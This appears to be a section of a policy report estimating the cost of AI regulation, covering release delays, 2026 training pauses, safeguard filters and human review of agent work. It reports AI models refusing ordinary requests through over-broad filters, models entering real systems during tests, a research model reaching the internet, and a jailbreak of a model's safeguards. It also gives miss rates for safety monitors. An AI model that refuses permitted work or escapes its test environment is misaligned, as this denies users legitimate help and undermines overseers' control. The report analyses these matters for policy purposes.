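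If compliance cost ten times The Future Society's estimate, it would come to about €14 million. That is 0.7% of €1.99 billion but about 15% of the cost of a $100 million training run, so the expense would not always be negligible. It would still be only about 3% of revenue for a developer that just meets California's $500 million threshold, which makes direct expense a weak objection to testing the largest developers. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the same €14 million would be about 14% of the investment. That is a good reason to leave such models below the threshold, as the final Act does by setting it at 10^25.

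The Future Society priced one evaluation per model, so the cost of an annual audit like the one in Illinois would have to be added to its estimate. Until auditors in Illinois have billed for such audits, estimators have to rely on the prices of comparable work. They should state how many hours they expect the auditor to need and how much of the work repeats checks the company has already paid for.

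### American estimates in hours

Rinehart (2025) collected two official American estimates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* One covers a rule proposed during the Biden administration, under which companies with very large models or computing clusters would have reported to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this, or 333 hours each. Three trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said the estimate was far too low.

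One executive suggested that the reports would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $150 an hour, that is 3,800 to 5,400 hours, about as long as the department expected all 15 companies to spend combined. But she ran a cryptocurrency payments business, so her figure is weaker evidence than one from a company the rule would have covered.

California estimated the cost of privacy rules that require businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data. Its economists assumed each business would spend 120 hours in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much. They added 240 to 360 hours of programming to let consumers opt out of automated decisions.

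The number of companies covered affects the total cost more than the hours of work for each one, so a light requirement on all businesses can cost society far more than a heavy one on a few developers. If all 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law had to make the assessment, they would spend $354 million in the first year. The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours would cost about $500,000 across the whole industry, even at the $100.61 an hour that California assumed for lawyers.

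Rinehart suspected that officials underestimate such burdens, and he asked three language models to estimate the first-year hours in the role of a compliance officer:

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

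Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official estimates. His figures support this for later years but not for the first year, when ChatGPT's estimates were partly or wholly below the official ones. The models' estimates also varied widely. For New York's RAISE Act, his estimate of one full-time employee represented a range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

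Nobody has compared the models' estimates with the time that companies actually spent, so the estimates cannot show which official figures are wrong. Agreement between the models would not show this either, because they were trained on much of the same text. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a check on officials' optimism. They may be useful for listing tasks that officials forgot, which a compliance officer could then price.

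His ten-year totals need more caution. Using official figures, he puts the cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But the figures he quotes are $207 million for the first year, an average across three assumptions about how many businesses must comply, and $31 million to $62 million for each later year. These add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years, even before discounting.

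Official estimates deserve suspicion. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 official paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Legislators could require a sample of companies to record the hours they spend on compliance in the first year, then use those records to replace the forecast.

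### Why small firms pay more

A quality management system costs roughly the same whether it covers one product or ten. On the CEPS figures from Renda and colleagues, setting one up would cost a firm with a single €170,000 AI system between 114% and 194% of its development budget, compared with 11% to 19% for a firm with ten such systems. They warned that this could keep small companies out of the market.

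The revenue thresholds in the frontier laws are high enough to largely avoid discouraging companies from growing. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first-year compliance cost of $580,000 in the invented example is about 0.1% of revenue.

Computing thresholds become less reliable at singling out large developers as computing gets cheaper. Only a rich company could afford a training run of 10^26 operations in 2023. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost a quarter as much after four years, and the rule would cover smaller firms. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by also setting a minimum training cost of more than $100 million. Legislators could instead base the threshold on a company's total spending on AI, which would also cover developers whose models get much of their ability from computing done after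 training.

The EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system does, so a small firm can face the full set of duties. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. It is an advocacy article, and its lower initial figure is close to the CEPS maximum for a new quality management system. *Making digital regulation work*, on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that following the Act's technical standards will cost small and medium-sized companies from about €200,000 a year. The standards bodies were planning about 35 standards, and a company may need 6 to 12 months to implement just one.

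These figures are uncertain, but all of them are large for a firm with one product. Experts at the CEPS workshop suggested shared platforms, so that small firms could split the cost of a quality management system. They also pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms. Either approach would lower the burden on these firms without exempting a dangerous use because its supplier is small. A subsidy moves the cost to taxpayers, so an estimate of the rule's total cost should still include the subsidy.

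### Whether AI will do the paperwork

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will make many of these duties cheaper. An AI agent could run standard safety tests, draft transparency reports, watch for incidents and track changes in the law. The paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI can bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This would help small firms most, because they are least able to afford compliance staff.

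The saving depends on what remains for people to do. In the invented example, if AI takes over 80% of the extra staff hours, staff costs fall from $180,000 to $36,000. The auditor still charges $400,000, so the total falls by only about a quarter. The paper acknowledges that some work needs human judgment or physical presence, and that software cannot shorten a mandatory waiting period.

Someone independent of the developer has to do some of the remaining work. If a company's model tests its next model, writes the report and answers the regulator's questions, compliance costs less, but the regulator still has only the developer's word. Marino and Lane, who want algorithms to check compliance continuously, warn that wrongly passing a system is the most serious mistake such a checker can make. An independent body could run the checker, though they note that it may have less access to the system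 than the developer does. They also say that remotely confirming the accuracy of information from untrusted suppliers is an open problem.

A trigger would need an independent check as well. Somebody has to decide when AI can do the work reliably, and the companies that the rule would bind have the best evidence. A developer that wanted to delay the rule could report that its agents still make too many mistakes. Legislators could reduce this problem by having an independent body test the agents on past compliance work and by setting a date when the rule takes effect regardless.

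## Estimating the cost of delayed and restricted use

Delay cost is the value people lose because a system reaches them later than it otherwise would. For a valuable model, it can far exceed the cost of staff and auditors. AI agents may do much of the paperwork, but they cannot recover the value lost while a finished system goes unused. Limits on who may use a system, or for what, have a similar cost, which continues until the developer lifts the limits.

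### Pricing a delay

The calculation needs the yearly gain from the new system over the one people already use, and the number of days that the requirement adds:

delay cost = yearly gain × days added / 365

Suppose a new model is worth $1.2 billion a year more than its predecessor (an invented figure, like the others in this calculation). Delaying its release by 30 days costs about $99 million, or $3.3 million a day. Less than five hours of delay costs as much as the $580,000 first-year compliance bill in the earlier example.

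The estimate has to count only the new model's gain over the old one, because people keep using the old one while they wait. If the developer's products earn $10 billion a year and a critic counts 30 days of that revenue as the cost of the delay, the result is $822 million, which is too high by a factor of more than eight.

The developer gains extra profit from an improved model, and users gain whatever the improvement is worth to them beyond any extra they pay. If the developer's gain is $400 million a year and the users' gain is $800 million, a 30-day delay costs the developer about $33 million and users about $66 million. Users lose much less if they can get an equally good model from a competitor in the meantime, and part of the developer's loss is then the competitor's gain. A developer's estimate of its own loss can therefore overstate or understate the loss to society.

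Good figures for the yearly gain are scarce. Fortune (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said the company's Claude Fable 5 model scored 10 to 20 points higher on benchmarks than its previous model, but benchmark points don't convert directly into dollars. The extra price customers pay for the newer model when both are on sale is better evidence. So is a randomised trial, because it doesn't rely on users' own estimates, and the programmers METR studied were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

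The number of days of delay also needs careful estimation, because a review can overlap with other release work. If a 30-day review starts when the developer has 25 days of other work left, it delays release by only five days, at a cost of about $16 million. If the developer has at least 30 days of work left, the review adds no delay. Government testers in the US and UK, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Testing alongside release work is less effective when the developer keeps changing the model, since results from an early version may not hold for the final one. A rule could accept early results and reserve the last few days for checking what changed.

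Review requirements can also delay updates. MeriTalk reports that the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would require a review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model, as well as before the first release. If a repaired safeguard counted as a substantial modification, users could wait 30 days for the repair. An exemption for changes that only tighten safeguards could prevent this delay.

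Halting training can cost more than delaying a release for the same length of time. Developers can keep working on the next model while a finished one is under review, but a training halt may delay every later model too. If a 30-day halt delays three successive models by 30 days each, and each is worth $1.2 billion a year more than the last, the developer loses about $296 million unless it catches up.

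### The stoppages of 2026

Much of the work that stopped in 2026 was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the company's summer pauses, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers its autumn pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's voluntary pauses, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the suspension that the US government imposed on it.

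| Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Cause | Who decided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, for about a month | Changes to the environments in which Anthropic trains its models | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could fix them | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 12 June to 1 July | Public access to Claude Fable 5; access to Claude Mythos 5 | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | US government | Anthropic |
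| Two weeks between mid-July and mid-August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach, and signs that Astra had critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Claude models had entered real systems during tests | Anthropic | Anthropic |
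| About 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | OpenAI | The Tribune |

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) confirms that the September pause has ended, but OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. During the pause, it used AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (Business Standard) reports that this took a vast amount of computing power. An estimate of the pause's cost would include that computing power as well as the lost time. It is less clear whether the other paused work has resumed. Anthropic said on 31 August that some high-risk environments remained paused, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1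 September.

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified them, and outsiders cannot easily do so. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the model's release date had been unclear even before the slowdown. Astra came out in September, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the length of the delay without knowing the original date.

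The cost of moving staff is easier to estimate. In the spring, Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. If each engineer spent two months (320 hours) on this work, their wages would total $7.2 million at the $150 an hour used earlier. This excludes the value of the postponed features to customers, which may have been far greater.

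### Which of these delays a law caused

Only the June suspension came from a government order. The rest were company decisions, so it would be wrong to attribute all their costs to regulation.

Voluntary and legally required delays can be hard to separate. OpenAI's published safety framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with critical cyber capabilities, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its published commitments, so some of Astra's delay may have been legally required by the time it happened. But OpenAI wrote that commitment itself, and companies can change their commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it withdrew that promise in February.

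Estimating the delay a law causes requires estimating how long the developer would have waited without it. After a public breach, a developer may pause for almost as long without the law, because customers and possible lawsuits also give it reasons to stop. A law that requires a two-week pause adds no delay if the company would have paused for two weeks anyway, but it would still delay a company that preferred to carry on.

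The June suspension is the clearest case of a legal delay. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, which used its export control powers. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

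The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat the test.

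Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Public access returned the next day, after Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. At the invented rate of $1.2 billion a year, 18 days would cost about $59 million. Users still had Anthropic's other models, so the loss was again only the difference between those and Fable 5. It would probably have been larger if customers had been building products on Fable 5 for months instead of three days.

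Much of this cost came from the way the government drafted the order. Because it took effect at once and depended on nationality, a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all of them. An order to block the reported technique within a few days might have addressed the same concern at much lower cost. The episode is weak evidence about the cost of a scheduled 30-day review, because a developer can plan around one. It is more relevant to the emergency powers in the SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills, and it supports the case for the rapid hearing that FRONTIER would offer. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a transparent and fair process.

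### The running cost of safeguards

Safeguards cost money for as long as a system runs. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored, though this varies widely between kinds of work. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on the monitored computing would therefore spend about $200 million a year on monitoring, twice the cost of the 30-day hold in the invented example. A legislator who considers only release delays could miss this larger expense.

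Filtering requests and answers is a separate cost. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are smaller AI systems that check both against written rules about what the main model may discuss. In early 2025, the company reported that the first set fit for practical use increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Refusals became a bigger problem with Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). This is hard to compare with the 2025 figure, because one session can contain many requests and some of the blocked requests were dangerous. But Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless.

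A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, so the user loses whatever the better model would have added, and perhaps some time. Suppose the filters block requests in 50,000 of a million sessions, 45,000 of them wrongly, and each mistake delays the user by two minutes. That is 1,500 hours, or $75,000 at $50 an hour. The estimate would be much higher for agents that work for hours, because one wrong stop can spoil a whole task. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

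The average also doesn't show that restrictions affect some users much more than others. Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so a biology teacher could hardly use it, while a tax lawyer might not have noticed the restriction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many everyday questions about health and education.

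Anthropic says the alternative to these broad filters was to hold the whole model back for "weeks or months". At the hypothetical rate, a 60-day hold would cost about $197 million, while blocking all biology use for the same period would cost about $10 million if biology accounts for 5% of the model's value. For a legislator who wants to limit one dangerous ability, restricting that use is often cheaper than delaying the release.

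The trend is less simple in cybersecurity, where the filter that ended the June suspension blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, about the model's September successor, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change rather than more accurate filters, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write the code to exploit them.

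Monitoring can also deter customers. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and acknowledged that this had real costs. It has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention while it prepares a system that stores the data under the customer's control.

### Defenders and scientists without access

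The models best at finding software flaws are also the most dangerous for an attacker to have, so developers release them to few people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026, including 150 that the company had just added. The new organisations came from 15 countries and included power, health care and communications organisations. Anthropic has since let security teams apply for access, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as still limited to vetted organisations.

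Restricting access harms defenders when attackers exploit flaws that the defenders would otherwise have found in time. Suppose that 1,000 organisations outside the programme each have one serious flaw that the model would have found 60 days sooner. If attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting each flaw in those 60 days, and a successful attack does $2 million of damage, the expected cost of the restriction is $20 million. An estimator has to weigh this against the damage from attacks that wider access would have made possible.

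That comparison depends on what attackers can already use. Restricting a model gives vetted defenders a head start if attackers cannot get a comparable one, but otherwise it mostly handicaps the defenders who are left out. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report found that widely available models had the ability the June order targeted, which suggests that attackers could already get it elsewhere. Anthropic now proposes to judge jailbreaks partly by how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, which would be a sensible test for regulators too.

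Scientists face a similar restriction. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Both companies have programmes that give vetted researchers fuller access. Anthropic developed its programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

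Under these programmes, eligible researchers wait for access instead of being denied it. If 10,000 of them would each gain $5,000 a year from the stronger model and approval takes 60 days, the wait costs about $8 million. Researchers who do not qualify, perhaps because they work at a small institution with no biosafety office, lose the gain for as long as the rule lasts. The estimate also omits the loss to patients who may get a treatment later, which could be much larger than the loss to researchers. Developers chose most of these limits themselves, so the estimated cost of a new law should include only the limits it adds.

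### How much of a lead a review would use

Anyone who argues that delay loses a race needs to estimate how long the lead is. One way is to measure the time between the leading model first reaching a given score and a rival's model matching it. Both models have to take the same test in the same set-up, because the software around a model can change its score as much as it changed Astra's.

Good measurements of the lead are hard to find, and its size varies by task. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. But Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's findings in the Amazon case, so there was no lead on that task. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, which suggests that the first row of this table may be the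 most realistic.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Share used if a review adds 5 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 33% | 66% |
| 6 months | 3% | 16% | 33% |
| 12 months | 1% | 8% | 16% |

Losing a third of a lead is a serious loss, so it is important to run the review alongside other release work. But the loss does not grow with every model if training continues during the review. A developer that releases each model 30 days late stays 30 days behind where it would have been. Repeated halts in training, however, would increase the delay each time.

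The table also assumes that the rival faces no review. American competitors would all have to follow the same federal law, so the lost lead matters mainly against foreign developers. Release dates also measure a commercial lead. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, the National Security Agency would have the model throughout the review, so the government could learn from it before the public could buy it.

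OpenAI's own pauses offer a rough comparison, though they stopped training rather than the release of a finished model. Its two-week summer pause and 11-day autumn pause total 25 days, or 27% of a three-month lead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but give it more confidence that it can proceed safely. The company evidently found it acceptable to stop training for a total of 25 days, close to the proposed review's basic length of 30 days. Dated test scores could show whether rivals gained on it during the pauses.

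## Estimating the cost of human review during use

The cost of human review grows with the amount of work a system does. If a person must check every result, doubling the output doubles the number of reviewers needed.

Suppose a company's agent makes 200 changes a day to its software, four of them faulty, and a person takes 15 minutes to review each change (the figures are invented). Reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day, the full-time work of just over six people. At the $150 an hour used earlier, this costs $7,500 a day, and in about 77 days the total matches the $580,000 first-year compliance bill in the earlier example. The European Commission estimates that human oversight of a high-risk system costs €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which would pay for about one day of this review.

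The company could spend less by having someone approve each action as the agent takes it, review only some of the changes, or wait for a filter to raise an alert.

### Approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. If each change in the example needs ten approvals of ten seconds each, the 2,000 approvals take less than six hours a day. The agent also has to wait for each approval, so nobody can leave it running overnight.

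This arrangement fails when people stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so the high rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. But when Claude asks them to approve a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but people seem to pay more attention to a few important questions than to hundreds of small ones.

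Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. A reviewer in the example, spending ten seconds on each request, would reach the fiftieth in under nine minutes.

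An AI filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands that the filter missed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support making the filter the default. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could delete her company's database. But many real users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. A law that required approval of every action would therefore also have to stop people from turning the checks off.

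### Reviewing every change

Reviewing a finished change lets a person see more than approving one command at a time, but it takes longer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to this kind of review at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed software change that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

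The average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If people also reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

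The company did not later reverse a larger share of its changes, so the missing reviews might have caught few problems. He and his colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals don't measure hidden defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain. This was one company with unusually large AI budgets, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

If each review took 15 minutes and reviewers' time cost $150 an hour, keeping up with the 23 extra pull requests per developer would have taken almost six hours a month and cost about $870. That is about as much as the $856 per developer the company was spending each month on Claude Code, which helped produce the extra work.

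The time per review may rise too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. If time rose in proportion, the 50 hours in the example would become about 56. In contrast, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to adoption. Some of that time is waiting, so anyone estimating the cost should ask reviewers to record the minutes they spend working.

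Human review is also becoming less common in the public code of AI developers and other large organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

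If the company in the example already reviews 68% of its changes, a law requiring it to review all of them would add only 64 reviews a day. Those reviews would take 16 hours and add $2,400 to the company's daily costs, instead of $7,500.

### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose the company reviews a random 10% of its changes, or 20 a day. This takes five hours. The sample misses all four faulty changes if each of them falls among the 180 that nobody reviews:

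P(miss all four) = (180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

The sample therefore includes, on average, only 0.4 of the four faulty changes. Even if reviewers recognise every fault they see, they have only about a 35% chance of finding any. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to about 19%.

Sampling is better at measuring a problem than at preventing one. If the agent makes four faulty changes every day, reviewers have an 88% chance of finding at least one within five days. By then the agent will have made 20 faulty changes, and the reviewers will have seen about two of them. That may be acceptable if the company can reverse a change later, but sampling does not protect against an action that immediately destroys data.

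The quality of review can matter as much as the quantity. If people reviewed all 200 changes but noticed only 13.6% of the faults, as in Anthropic's study, they would have a 44% chance of finding at least one of the four. Reviewers who noticed every fault would have a 35% chance after checking only 20 changes. The 13.6% rate is probably too low for this case, because someone who spends 15 minutes on a change should do much better than someone who spends seconds on a command. But a company with overloaded reviewers could pay for 50 hours of review and get little more than it would from five careful hours.

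### Reviewing the riskiest changes

The same five hours of review will catch more faults if the company can tell which changes are most likely to be faulty. Suppose it ranks changes by what they affect, and the top 20, which touch customer records, payments or access permissions, contain three of the four faults. Reviewers who check those 20 will find three faulty changes a day instead of 0.4. Ranking works better than random sampling as long as the top tenth of changes contains more than a tenth of the faults.

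Reviewers don't necessarily give riskier changes more scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Pull requests from developers who did not own the code, and presumably knew it less well, went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Some random checks are still necessary, because otherwise nobody will notice faults that the ranking misses. The company could spend four hours on the 16 riskiest changes and one hour on four random changes from the other 184. If those 184 included one faulty change each day, the random checks would find one about every 46 days. That is slow, so a company that depends heavily on its ranking should check more changes at random.

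A filter can do the ranking and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a two-stage filter. The quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The test set contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

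With the first stage alone, the company in the example would get about 20 alerts a day. Investigating them would take five hours and uncover an average of 3.7 of the four faulty changes. With both stages, the company would get about four alerts a day, and investigating them would take one hour and uncover an average of 3.3. The filter would probably do worse on faulty software than these figures suggest, because Anthropic tested it on agents that exceeded their instructions, which is a different kind of fault.

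| Way of reviewing | Hours a day | Faulty changes a careful reviewer would find, out of 4 | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 5.6 | Unclear, because each approval lasts seconds | People approve out of habit |
| Review every change | 50 | 4 | Reviewers fall behind and skim |
| Review a random 10% | 5 | 0.4 | Most faults are outside the sample |
| Review the riskiest 10% | 5 | 3, if the ranking is good | Nobody sees faults that the ranking misses |
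| Respond to alerts, first stage only | 5 | 3.7 | False alarms wear reviewers out |
| Respond to alerts, both stages | 1 | 3.3 | Nobody sees what the filter misses |

False alarms make up a larger share of alerts when faults are rare. With the first stage alone, about four in five alerts in the example are false. If only one change in 500 were faulty, about 98% of alerts would be false, and reviewers might start dismissing them as readily as they approve commands. Anthropic says the filter is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

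Whether a particular review is worth its cost also depends on the damage a fault would do. Let *p* be the chance that a change is faulty, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices the fault, and *H* the harm that catching it would prevent. If reviewers never reject sound changes, a review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *H* > cost of the review.

A 15-minute review costs $37.50. In the example, *p* is 2% for an average change, so if reviewers notice 80% of faults, a review is worthwhile when a fault would cost more than about $2,300. For the 20 riskiest changes, *p* is 15% and the threshold falls to about $310. A change with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty is worth reviewing only if the fault would cost more than about $47,000.

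### When a reviewer improves the result

A reviewer improves accuracy only by catching the system's errors, and reviewers sometimes miss them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

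Most of those systems predate generative AI, but the pattern has held since. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative systems. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. For example, a doctor may diagnose better with a strong system than without it, but still do worse than the system alone because the doctor sometimes overrules it wrongly.

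This supports part of the argument that overseers make a better system worse, at least for average accuracy on ordinary tasks. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include a test of the AI alone, and results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of it. More importantly, most such experiments count correct answers, so they are little help in estimating the value of having someone who can stop a rare disaster.

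Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, for example, the AI decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, in which a system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, people have chosen more accurately from such a set than from all possible answers.

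AI agents still seem to need human help with long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on work that its researchers gave to AI agents over six months. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier produced this figure, which OpenAI calls preliminary. Nobody knows how many of those tasks would have succeeded without intervention, and the figure excludes failed tasks, including any that failed because a person intervened.

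The review workload could also become a problem at OpenAI's research organisation, which by mid-August was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If checking a day of agent work took one hour, each researcher would spend about three hours a day checking.

Human review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, has time to use that knowledge, and can act before harm happens. It mostly adds cost when the reviewer sees the same information as a system that independent tests have shown to be better at the task, or when the company could cheaply undo a mistake.

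### Requiring oversight that people cannot provide

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that a bad oversight rule can do harm as well as waste money. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often can't. Under such a policy, an agency can adopt a faulty system and reassure the public that a person checks every decision. If the system does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

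Overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Green, whom Hindi (2025) quotes in *Green*. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence. Training and better explanations have helped only inconsistently. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the system.

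Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think oversight can work under four conditions. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. An overseer whose stop button isn't connected lacks the first, and one whose job is too dull to hold anyone's attention lacks the third. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can make the work more meaningful and help overseers master it, which should improve their motivation.

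Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers go wrong when they respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person. They would regulate the person and the machine as one system, as regulators already do with railways and nuclear reactors. They also point out that a person can have roles other than correcting errors, such as slowing a process down, keeping it running when the machine fails, or treating those affected with dignity. Unless a rule states which role it intends, nobody can tell whether it is working.

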